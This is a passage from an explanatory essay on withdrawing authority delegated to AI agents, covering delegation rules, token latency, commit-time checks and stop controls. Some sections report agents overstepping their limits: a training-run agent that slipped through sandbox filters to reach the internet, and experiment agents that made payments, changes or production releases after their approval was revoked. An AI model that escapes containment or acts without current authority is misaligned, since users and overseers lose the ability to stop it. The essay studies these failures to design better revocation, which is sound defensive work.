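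The perfect score on shared agents shows only that the software applies VERA's rule correctly, since the rule exists to preserve agents that have another delegator. The 500 traces also cover only 25 different cases, all designed by the researchers. Better evidence that the problem is common comes from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from the applications' code, and 31 contained a component with several predecessors. However, these graphs show how programs pass work along, which isn't always how they pass authority.

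VERA also lets one company check another's revocation without asking a central server. Companies sign the delegations they make, and each agent's company signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted, so nobody can hide M's delegation to make C look cut off. Checking the proof of a revocation took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. A company runs this check once per revocation, not at every action.

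Under VERA's rule, any one surviving chain is enough. Suppose P may make large payments only if both T and a budget agent authorise them. If the budget agent withdraws its authorisation, a chain through T remains, so the rule would still let P pay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies requiring several approvals need a different rule. They also leave aside how everyone who must act on a revocation learns of it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that even revoking a whole branch may not stop work that an agent has already handed on.

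### What databases did in 1976

Database designers have faced the same problem. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how IBM's System R let a table's creator grant privileges on it and allow the recipients to grant them to others. Revoking a grant was meant to leave the system as if the grant had never occurred, so users who had received a privilege through that grant kept it only if they also held it from an independent source.

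The source had to be independent of the revoked grant. Suppose the creator grants a privilege to Xavier, Xavier grants it to Yasmin, and Yasmin grants it back to Xavier. When the creator revokes the original grant, Xavier still appears to hold the privilege from Yasmin, but she had it only from him. System R avoided this problem by recording the time of each grant. A grant survived only if the person who made it still held the privilege from an earlier grant.

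Griffiths and Wade's timing rule can give a different result from VERA's. Suppose T authorises C on Monday, C passes the permission to D on Tuesday, and M gives C the same permission on Wednesday. If T withdraws on Thursday, D keeps the permission under VERA, because a chain now runs from Ana through M and C to D. Under the timing rule, D loses it, because without T's delegation C would have had no permission to give D on Tuesday. For D to regain it, C would have to delegate again.

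Griffiths and Wade also saw that a delegator might not want authority to survive through somebody else. T can't see what M has granted to C, so it can't predict who will keep authority after it withdraws. They therefore let users label grants. T could label its delegation "Lisbon", and C could pass it to D under the same label. When T withdrew, D would lose the permission even though C still held one from M. Labels let the delegator decide in advance whether authority can survive through another grant, whereas VERA applies the same rule to every withdrawal.

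To support any of these rules, a system must record who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions isn't enough. Suppose Ana has authorised M, and M has authorised C. Ana may also have authorised C directly. The list is the same either way, but if Ana dismisses M, C keeps its authority only if she also authorised it directly.

Choi and colleagues prove that for N agents and one permission, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can match on who reaches whom and still require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion histories, though a program needs only 45 bits to tell them apart. Limiting each agent to one delegator reduces the memory needed in large networks, but C could then have only one of T and M as its delegator.

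An ordinary program can easily keep the record, but a language model can easily lose track of it. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 32 pairs of histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after a revocation. With the full history, the model got both decisions right in 30 pairs. With a 256-token extract, it got both right in none, because the extracts were identical within each pair. Two open models that had to keep their own notes got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record. In a separate test, a program outside the model blocked all eight unauthorised actions that the model attempted.

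### Why the reason for withdrawal matters

Ana might dismiss an agent because she no longer needs it, or because she suspects it of leaking her calendar. The two cases call for different revocations. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possibilities by three choices, which together give eight kinds of revocation:

| Choice | Milder form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
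| Propagation | Local: only the delegate loses authority | Global: so does everyone who received it from the delegate |
| Dominance | Weak: authority from other delegators stays | Strong: the revoker overrides delegators whose own authority depends on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: others can grant the authority again | Negative: a ban blocks it until the revoker lifts the ban |

Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, illustrate the first choice with an example from an office. When an employee moves to another post, it makes sense to keep the permissions they gave to colleagues, but if the employee abused their rights, those permissions should be revoked along with the employee's own.

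In these terms, VERA's rule is global, weak and deleting. It suits Ana if T no longer needs C. If she thinks C is leaking her calendar, a weak revocation lets C keep working through M. A strong revocation would override both T and M, because their authority comes from her. She would probably also want a ban, since an agent that still needs a calendar could otherwise delegate to C again within seconds.

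Cramer and colleagues found that under the original definitions of bans, a person could keep access even if every chain leading to them passed through somebody who had banned them. Their safer definition closes this gap, but they prove that it makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Limiting the length of chains makes the problem manageable. A depth limit like AgentCap's could therefore make bans practical as well as keep delegation under control.

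### When the agent itself changes

An agent can change after it receives a delegation, even if nobody withdraws it. For example, after Ana authorises T, its developer might switch it to another model or give it new tools. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a grant state in advance which changes leave it valid. After any other change, a program outside the agent would block the grant, even if the agent's next action looked harmless.

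They identify six kinds of change that may matter:

- the model, instructions or memory that guide the agent
- its tools and credentials
- the agents it delegates to
- the phase of the task
- outside text that becomes a lasting influence, such as a web page saved to memory
- the checks around the agent, such as approval rules

A task can enter a new phase while the agent stays the same. When T moves from comparing hotels to paying for one, its actions become much harder to undo. A system that monitors only changes to T's software would not detect this shift.

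Zhang and Zhang add a fixed ceiling on what the agent may ever do under the grant. Below that ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink freely and can grow if it meets set conditions, such as passing a test. Good results can't raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced the evidence itself. The proposal is a formal model without measurements, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt useful work after a harmless update.

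*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also recalculates an agent's authority after each relevant change. It notes that a safety test of version 17 of the software around a model can still be genuine and unexpired but no longer apply once the agent runs on version 18.

Copying causes a different problem, because each copy may pass every check even though the copies together can spend more than was granted. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200. Two copies of T could likewise spend 4,000 euros of Ana's money. Zhu and Wang therefore divide the remaining budget among the copies. If T has already spent 1,150 euros, its two successors might get 500 and 350.

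Replacement must end the old version's authority and start the new one's in a single step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to buy. If T's developer later restores an older version, the restored version counts as a new agent, and the 1,150 euros stay spent. When Ana revokes a version's authority, every version descended from it loses authority too. A copy that was offline at the time fails the next time it tries to act, and can continue only under a new, independent grant.

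Zhu and Wang's program made the expected decision in all 32 of their prepared cases, each run in two ways. These cases test the design against failures they had foreseen. The system requires each version of an agent to have a single parent, so it doesn't cover an agent made by merging two others.

### Who takes over

If Ana removes a delegate, she may want another to step in. Liquid democracy offers a model for this called ranked delegation, in which each voter lists several delegates in order of preference. A lower choice can take over when the chain of delegations through a higher one ends with somebody who doesn't vote, or forms a loop in which nobody votes. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) analyses this method.

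A ranked list of delegates often leaves several routes to a voter, so the system needs a rule for choosing one. Suppose Ana ranks Ben first and Eva second. Ben's first choice is Cleo, Cleo's first choice is Finn, and only Eva and Finn vote. A *depth-first* rule follows the highest-ranked choices that lead to a voter, so Finn casts Ana's vote. A *breadth-first* rule takes the shortest route, which leads to Eva. *MinSum* adds up the ranks along each route and takes the route with the lowest total. It also picks Eva, because her route scores 2 and Finn's scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

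Brill and colleagues compared the rules in 1,000 simulated networks of 1,000 voters. The table gives the average over these networks of the most extreme value in each:

| Rule | Longest route | Lowest choice used | Largest share of votes held by one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 3.4 steps | 10.0 | 2% |
| MinSum | 5.5 steps | 4.8 | 2% |
| Depth-first | 22.9 steps | 3.0 | 7% |

MinSum seems a sensible compromise because it avoids both very long routes and delegates the voter ranked low. But the researchers had to simulate the rankings because they knew of no real data on ranked delegation.

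Backups can also undo a withdrawal. Suppose Ana removes Ben because she no longer trusts him, and her backup, Eva, becomes her first choice. If Eva delegates to Ben, Ana's vote goes back to him. In Brill and colleagues' model, voters can rank delegates but cannot exclude anyone. A ban like the one in Hagström and colleagues' classification would solve this, although no source proposes it for votes.

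No source applies ranked delegation to agent permissions either, but Ana could name a second travel agent, S, to replace T. S and T shouldn't have active permission to book at the same time, or both might buy a ticket. Zhu and Wang's method of replacement would suit this case, with S taking over whatever remains of the 2,000 euros when T loses its authority. S would then have to make its own delegation to P, because P's authority to pay came from T.

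## How long a withdrawal takes to have effect

Suppose Ana decides that T may no longer spend her money. T might keep buying until the services it uses have learned of her decision and enforced it. The time these two steps take, from her decision until no further action can rely on the old authority, is the *revocation latency*. T can also do damage earlier, before Ana notices that something is wrong and while she decides what to do.

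If T takes r actions a minute, the number of actions it can take after it first goes wrong is at most

r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to spread the news + time to enforce it).

Ana might need 20 minutes to notice a problem and 5 to decide to revoke T's authority, and the revocation might take another 5 to spread and take effect. At 10 actions a minute, T could take 300 actions in that time. Only 50 of them would come after her decision, so a faster revocation system would prevent at most a sixth of the total.

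How quickly a withdrawal must take effect depends on how quickly the delegate's actions do. In liquid democracy, a vote has no effect until the count, which may be a week away, so a member who takes two days to recall a delegation may lose nothing. An AI agent can book a hotel in seconds, and some bookings can't be stopped once it has sent the request.

### Instant recall in voting

Google Votes came close to the ideal of instant recall. Hardt and Lopes explain that employees could add or remove delegations until an issue closed, and the software fixed each person's voting power only in the final tally. Until then, it showed delegates an estimate of how many votes they would cast. If Ana removed Ben as her delegate an hour before closing, he lost her vote even if he had already filled in his ballot.

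Ana still had to notice Ben's vote in time to react. Voters could also change their ballots until an issue closed, so Ben could switch sides in the last minute and leave Ana no chance to react, even if the software notified her.

In DAOs, by contrast, revoking a delegation often has no effect on a vote that has already started. A member's voting power depends on how many of the project's tokens they hold (units of a cryptocurrency, not the credentials that agents carry). RareSkills' *ERC20 Votes*, a guide to the standard code for such tokens, explains that a holder can change or revoke a delegation at any time. But OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the documentation for a widely used set of voting programs, describes a *snapshot* that fixes everyone's voting power when voting on a proposal starts.

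The snapshot prevents people from voting twice with the same tokens. *Do we need to delegate votes before a proposal is active?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, gives the example of Alice, who votes with 10 tokens and then sends them to Bob. Without a snapshot, Bob could vote with them too, and 10 tokens would produce 20 votes. Balancer's *Snapshot*, a guide for members of a cryptocurrency project, adds that a fixed date stops people from borrowing many tokens just for the vote.

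One of OpenZeppelin's code examples sets a one-day delay between a proposal and the start of voting, and a one-week voting period. Suppose someone makes a proposal at noon on Monday. The software takes the snapshot at noon on Tuesday, and voting closes a week later. If Ana recalls her delegation on Monday evening, Ben loses her votes on this proposal, but if she waits until Wednesday, he can use them until voting closes the following Tuesday. She can't override him by voting herself, because the tokens count for whoever held the delegation at the snapshot. A DAO of this kind therefore has no equivalent of LiquidFeedback's suspension, and a delegate can keep using recalled votes on open proposals for up to a week.

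The one-day delay gives members time to react to a proposal before the snapshot. But the voting platform Agora fixes voting power when someone creates the proposal, according to *governance tokens*, part of its documentation. Ana would have to recall her delegation before she knew what the vote was about.

OpenZeppelin also offers an extension that keeps voting open for a minimum time after a proposal reaches quorum, the number of votes it needs to be valid. This protects against a large voter who waits until the end to decide the result alone. Other members get time to respond with their own votes, but anyone whose tokens counted for a delegate at the snapshot still can't withdraw that voting power for the proposal.

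Google Votes needed no snapshot because each employee had one vote and couldn't transfer it. Polkadot, a blockchain network, lets holders transfer tokens but prevents double voting by locking them. Under its rules in 2025, holders could give their votes more weight by accepting a longer lock, from 7 days for normal weight to 224 days for six times the weight. When a holder ended a delegation, the delegate immediately lost the votes in open referendums, but the holder couldn't sell the tokens until the lock ran out.

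Even an instant recall doesn't help members who have forgotten that they delegated. Since 2025, the Internet Computer, another blockchain network, has gradually reduced the voting power of members who go six months without voting or confirming their delegations. Their voting power reaches zero after another month, and their delegations then lapse. Cardano, a third network, instead marks delegates as inactive if they cast no vote for 100 days, and leaves the votes delegated to them out of the total. This removes absent delegates, but a delegate who votes badly can keep a forgotten delegation indefinitely by voting regularly.

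### Tokens that outlive a withdrawal

Agents' tokens also expire, usually within minutes or hours. Services often check only the token itself, so T's current token may keep working until it expires, even after Ana has revoked T's access.

At 10 actions a minute, T can take up to 600 actions after the withdrawal with a 60-minute token, and up to 50 with a 5-minute token. These are the worst cases, in which Ana withdraws just after T receives a token. If she is equally likely to withdraw at any point in the token's life, the averages are 300 and 25. Other limits still apply, so if a program enforces the ceiling of 2,000 euros, T can spend only what remains of it.

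OAuth also has a *revocation endpoint*, an address where a program can send a token to cancel it before it expires. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, point out that, according to the 2013 standard for this endpoint, some servers may receive notice of a cancellation later than others. How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how the services that accept the token communicate with the server that issued it.

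The service can instead ask the authorisation server about the token every time T uses it. If every service did this, T's next request after the withdrawal would fail. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on authority at each tool call, because a broad credential granted at the start may no longer fit the user, the task or the circumstances.

A less demanding method is *continuous access evaluation*. The identity provider, the system that logs users in, sends the service a signed message when something important changes, such as Ana ending a session, so the service can accept tokens without checking each one with the provider. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body, has drafted standards for these messages. The provider can push each message to the services, or the services can collect messages at regular intervals.

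Agents can also hold credentials that lapse unless a regular signal from the parent renews them. Deochake proposed this for groups of AI agents in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026). Suppose the signal comes every 10 seconds and T's credential lapses after 30 seconds without one. Ana can then stop T by stopping the signal, without having to reach T or the services it uses. At 10 actions a minute, T can take at most five more actions. In a chain, the system must also prevent T from renewing P's credential past the expiry of T's own. Otherwise each further agent in the chain could add another 30 seconds.

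In 2025, the large providers documented delays ranging from minutes to hours. Microsoft gave ordinary access tokens in Entra ID, its identity service, a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. Where it used continuous access evaluation, it extended token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours and warned that notice of a revocation could take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At T's pace of ten actions a minute, an agent could take 150 actions in those 15 minutes. If the notice never arrived, it could take 16,800 actions before a 28-hour token expired.

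Google Cloud told customers that permission changes usually took effect within two minutes but could take seven minutes or more, and that removing someone from a group could take hours to take effect. Amazon Web Services issued temporary credentials that could last up to 12 hours. Administrators couldn't cancel these credentials individually, so they had to add a rule refusing every session that began before a given time.

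### What faster checks cost

Shorter tokens mean more traffic to the authorisation server. If a token lasts L minutes, T can take up to 10L actions after a withdrawal and must renew its token 60/L times an hour, so halving L halves the maximum number of actions but doubles the renewals. The table extends the comparison to the other methods.

| Method | Most actions after withdrawal | Messages per hour of work |
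|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 600 | 1 |
| 5-minute token | 50 | 12 |
| Signal every 10 seconds, lapse after 30 | 5 | 360 |
| Check at every use | 0, apart from calls already accepted | 600 |

Checking every call is a light load for one agent, at a few hundred small messages an hour, but a company with 100,000 agents would have to handle 60 million an hour. Every agent would also depend on the service that answers those messages. If that service failed for four minutes and agents renewed their tokens at evenly spread times, about 7% of agents with 60-minute tokens would need a new one during the failure, compared with 80% of agents with 5-minute tokens. If services checked every call, the failure would affect every active agent.

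On 4 December 2024, OpenAI's identity system lost its connection to a store of network addresses for an hour and a half, according to the company's account of the outage. Requests stalled for 30 seconds until the system fell back on a saved address. By then, many of the programs that had sent them had timed out, and 45% of requests to OpenAI's API failed.

When a service can't reach the authorisation server, it can *fail closed* and refuse the request, or *fail open* and allow it. Failing closed stops legitimate work, while failing open keeps agents running but lets an attacker who holds T's token keep using it after revocation by cutting the service off from the server. In Ana's case, it would be reasonable to let T keep searching during an outage, but not to let P pay for a flight.

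Liu and colleagues compared ten methods in a simulation of 1,000 *gateways*, programs that stand between agents and their tools and decide whether to let each call through. In the main test, someone deliberately withheld news of a revocation from a fifth of the gateways. The table shows five of the methods. A stale call is one that a gateway allows after the authority behind it has ended.

| Method | Messages per gateway | Result |
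|---|---|---|
| Ask at every call, fail closed | 600 | Legitimate work loses 20% of its availability |
| Ask at every call, fail open | 600 | No record that the revocation took hold |
| Let credentials expire after 60 seconds | Not reported | No record that the revocation took hold |
| Read a signed list of revocations every 10 seconds | 6 | About 51 stale calls per gateway |
| Push the news, with gateways repairing one another's gaps | 8 | About 0.9 stale calls per gateway |

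Only the last two methods met all the requirements Liu and colleagues set in advance. When someone withheld the news from half the gateways, pushing with repair still kept stale calls to about 1.7 per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1. Reading the list still met all the requirements. These results come from simplified models of each method, not tests of real products, and the ranking depends on the limits. For example, with the news withheld from half the gateways, a bank might accept three or four extra messages per gateway to avoid about 49 stale payments.

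### When the news arrives but nothing changes

A revocation can also reach the right company and still fail to stop anything. VERA and similar rules determine who should lose authority. Liu and colleagues study how to tell whether they have in fact lost it. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a signed message in a queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
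4. The receiving system verifies the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the old authority starts to refuse it and sends back a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect through any of these gateways during a set period of observation.

They argue that evidence from the first four stages can't establish that a revocation is complete. The issuer and the receiver can have exactly the same records in two different cases. In one, every gateway has received the revocation and refuses T's calls. In the other, a broken connection inside the receiving company keeps the revocation from reaching one gateway, which lets T make a payment. Someone who sees only those records can't distinguish the two cases, so they can't reliably tell whether the revocation succeeded.

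To measure the consequences, the researchers set up eight gateways on a network of 16 machines. Receiver A passed revocations to four of the gateways and receiver B to the other four. After each revocation, they sent 225 calls that would each create a file or a database entry, 112 of them through B's gateways. With everything working, the gateways refused every call. The researchers then blocked only the connection from B to its gateways. B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls, and every one took effect. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every call.

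The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a separate set of machines. The 49.8% share of calls that got through reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers. It isn't an estimate of how often such faults occur in practice, which nobody has measured.

A further test used a live agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files and databases, twice under each condition, and lost its authority after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more attempts across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, which all went through and changed files or data 145 times. The agent usually gave up soon after a refusal, so enforcement also reduced the number of calls it attempted.

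The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and completed only 4 of 60 tasks across all conditions. A stronger agent might work faster, or might search harder for another way in after a refusal, so the ratio of 344 to 31 is a poor guide to current systems.

Having two ways to deliver news of a withdrawal doesn't automatically solve the problem. In the software that Liu and colleagues used, once B had acknowledged a pushed message, the sender no longer listed it as waiting, so B couldn't collect it later by asking for new messages. A useful backup has to start by checking which receipts are missing, or keep the message available until every gateway has confirmed.

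For Ana, this means that "revoked" on a screen may describe only the first stage. Liu and colleagues propose that the system report whether a revocation is complete, partial, uncertain or violated, and keep a violation on record even if the missing receipt arrives later. Important workflows could pause new tool calls until all the receipts are in. Liu and colleagues' tracking program can still be wrong if it doesn't account for every gateway, and its results don't cover calls after the observation period. Storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took almost four seconds, which they say would have to improve before real use.

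### Two withdrawals that came late

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI found a gap in the filters around its closed test environment and began sending questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff shut it down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

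OpenAI was ending a training run, not revoking a permission a user had granted, but the same delays applied. Noticing the problem took minutes, and nearly all the remaining time passed after a person knew about it. At T's pace, an agent could take 1,500 actions in two and a half hours.

OpenAI has since described a much faster way to stop its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system now connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system itself goes down, model output also stops. It works alongside the sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described on 18 November 2026.

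The 35 seconds begin with the decision to withdraw, so they cover only communicating and enforcing it. The decision can have its own time limit. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. An agent at T's pace could take 300 actions in that half hour, but only about six in the 35 seconds. Stopping at every alert would be faster but would interrupt work whenever the alert was false.

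OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Few users of an AI travel agent would pay for that much monitoring, and OpenAI's halt time applies to its own research systems, not to permissions that customers grant to agents.

In the other case, the slow part was discovering the problem. Drift, a sales chatbot from the company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' records at Salesforce. Attackers stole these tokens and, according to Google's threat intelligence team, used them to copy data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the copying began. The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection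 on 9 August, but Google didn't report this until 28 August, when it revoked those tokens.

Shorter access tokens would have done little about a delay of 12 days. If a thief also has the refresh token, they can renew a 5-minute access token each time it expires. Tokens that require the sender to prove possession of a secret key would be a better defence, provided the thief didn't steal the key too. The later discovery about email also shows that a company can easily cut off the connection it knows about and leave a similar one open.

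### Third parties who haven't heard

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its *apparent authority*. A third party can still hold the principal to a deal if it reasonably believes the agent has authority and this belief comes from something the principal did. In the English case of Summers v Solomon (1857), a shop owner had regularly paid for jewellery that his manager ordered. The manager left, ordered more in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he hadn't told the supplier that the manager had left.

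The rule makes the person best able to spread news of a withdrawal bear the loss when that news is slow. If Ana has let T book with the same hotel for years and then dismisses T without telling the hotel, the hotel would have a similar argument for charging her for T's later bookings. The comparison isn't exact, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as agents in the legal sense. A receipt from each service could still matter in such a dispute, because the hotel's would show when it learned that T's authority had ended.

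## Actions already under way when authority is withdrawn

Even a revocation that reaches every service at once can come too late for work that T has already started. Suppose T has paid 1,150 euros for Ana's flight and is halfway through booking the hotel when she withdraws its authority. The authorisation server cancels T's token, and the travel company ends the process in which T was running. Four pieces of work can still go ahead:

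| Unfinished work | Why it can continue |
|---|---|
| A payment of 780 euros in the bank's queue | The bank accepted it from P while the authority was valid and may not check again |
| A hotel room on hold until midnight | The hotel's own system keeps the hold and turns it into a booking when the money arrives |
| A job due at eight the next morning, which adds the trip to Ana's calendar | A separate scheduler starts the job, whether or not T is running |
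| A meeting room that C has asked D to reserve | D may use a credential of its own |

Revoking a token stops new requests that rely on it, but doesn't recall a message that another service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* adds that an agent may have used the token to obtain a second credential, or to prepare a transaction that the service will complete without checking the token again. The other services may also continue after being asked to cancel. MCP and A2A both treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

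Payments by cheque have the same weakness. *ActWithin* (2026) describes a company that corrects a payee's name by cancelling the cheque and issuing another. The recipient can still deposit the first cheque unless the bank separately stops it. In an audit of the City University of New York, the state comptroller found a duplicate payment of $544. Someone had cashed the original cheque before the stop was in place, and the university never recovered the money.

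### Checking authority at the commit point

The *commit point* is the last moment at which a system can still stop an action before it takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorisation*, under which a service carries out an action only if at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that action at its commit point. A justification has up to five parts. For Ana's hotel payment they could be:

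- a live grant: Ana's approval of the payment still stands
- current premises: the facts behind her approval haven't changed, such as the room being refundable
- completed dependencies: the hotel has confirmed that it is holding the room
- an exact match: the payee, the amount and the booking are the ones she approved
- an open path: nobody has cancelled this part of T's work

The service must check the justification and carry out the action in a single step. If the bank checked and then paid one second later, Ana could withdraw her approval in between and still lose the money.

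An approval can go out of date without anyone revoking it if the facts it was based on change. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with two agent sessions working on one file. While the first session's change was waiting for approval, the second session saved a newer version. Once the change was approved, the system checked who was acting, on which file and with what permission, but not whether the file had changed, so the first session overwrote the newer version.

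All the parts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves a refundable room. The hotel then makes the offer non-refundable, and she approves the change but soon withdraws that second approval. A program that checks each part separately finds a grant still in force from the first approval and an up-to-date description of the room from the second. Both are genuine, so the program pays for the non-refundable room even though no remaining approval covers that payment.

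The rule requires a single justification J that satisfies every part s (∃J ∀s). The faulty program checks only that every part has some justification, possibly a different one for each part (∀s ∃J). Santos-Grueiro calls this *pooling* and prevents it by requiring each piece of evidence to be labeled with the justification it belongs to. So far, pooling has appeared only in cases constructed for testing.

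An action can still go ahead if one justification for it fails but another complete one remains. If Ana and a colleague have each approved the same payment and Ana withdraws her approval, the bank can still pay on the colleague's. VERA similarly lets an agent keep its authority as long as one chain survives.

A vote count that resolves delegations when an issue closes already works this way, although no source makes the comparison. The software checks whether Ana's delegation to Ben still exists, whether it covers the issue and whether she has voted herself. A DAO's snapshot, by contrast, fixes delegations before voting starts.

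A count is the easier case because one program holds all the records, whereas Ana's approval and her money may be with different organisations. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a *reservation*, a short-lived permit that covers exactly one action and works only once. The paying service uses it up as it pays. However, a reservation can stay valid after Ana withdraws her approval. If it lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued.

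### How agents behave when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws that developers have since fixed, for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw. In 12 cases the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed in the meantime. For example, permission to transfer a file on one machine also worked on another. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

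An experiment then tested whether agents notice a change themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval disappeared or one of the conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each task ran with two different changes, which gives 36 runs per model and condition. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised action:

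| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. Without a signal, an agent could not discover that an approval had been withdrawn. It could have discovered some other changes by rereading the records, but all five models acted without authority in more than half of those cases. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 checked it after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

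Notifying the agent of a withdrawal worked well for the three strongest models, but the notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it. A notice also can't help if the withdrawal comes after the agent last looks for one, so the service still has to check whether the authority is valid.

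A second experiment used the coding agent OpenHands, which fixed bugs and then published the result. The release service silently revoked permission to publish to production, the version that real users run. When the service checked only that the code was consistent, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 changes despite the revocation. When it also checked the approval at the commit point, none reached production. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test area for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped.

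All the code, including the 12 unauthorised releases, passed its tests, so a score based on finished work would have counted those releases as successes. The official scorer of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, gave full marks to runs in which the agent changed a customer's account after losing permission.

CommitGate, the program that selects a justification, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler check of the same evidence. On average, it added less than a millisecond to a complete transaction of about 50 milliseconds. Competition for the same record had a larger effect. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change put the other 15 approvals out of date.

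### What people expect of a stop button

Agent frameworks, the toolkits with which developers build agents, also offer controls for pausing and stopping. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, compared what the names and documentation of these controls lead users to expect with what happened in six frameworks, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met every expectation:

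| Control | What users expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing sensitive happens until someone decides | Five frameworks let some actions take effect during the wait |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | In the same five, it could already have happened |
| Resuming after a pause | No action happens twice | Two frameworks repeated an action, and three did not |
| Cancellation | Nothing more happens once the user sees that the run has stopped | All six let an action finish afterwards in at least one set-up |
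| Timeout | Nothing happens after the deadline | Four let an action take effect late, and two did not |

CrewAI asks for human review only after an action, so the first two expectations don't apply to it. Khan describes the results as a mismatch, not necessarily a set of bugs, because the developers implied these guarantees but did not formally promise them. The differences between frameworks show that better behaviour is possible.

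Khan also ran four language models on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tended to expose the approval problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the system was waiting for an approval decision. The rate ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. The conditions for the failure seldom arose in ordinary customer-service tasks. Khan found 13 public reports of related problems, but none in which a user described an action taking effect during an approval pause.

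The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds each action until someone decides on it, makes rejections final, and blocks repeated actions and any action from a cancelled run. It stopped the failures in all six frameworks and reduced the 215 early actions to none. In a test on customer-service tasks, it blocked no legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

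SoundGate protects only actions that pass through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass the gate unless the operating system blocks every other route. SoundGate also can't recall actions it has released, so if Ana cancels after the gate has let P's payment go to the bank, her cancellation can't bring it back.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

A gate in front of T doesn't reveal what remains at the bank, the hotel and the scheduler. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* therefore defines *root-scoped quiescence*, the state in which a withdrawn authorisation can cause no new action and the records account for everything it set in motion earlier. The "root" is the original authorisation, here Ana's grant to T. Reaching this state takes four steps:

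1. The authorisation server records the withdrawal and issues no further authority under the grant.
2. Each service sets up a *fence*, a check that refuses any later action based on the grant.
3. Each service lists its remaining work and provides a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence.
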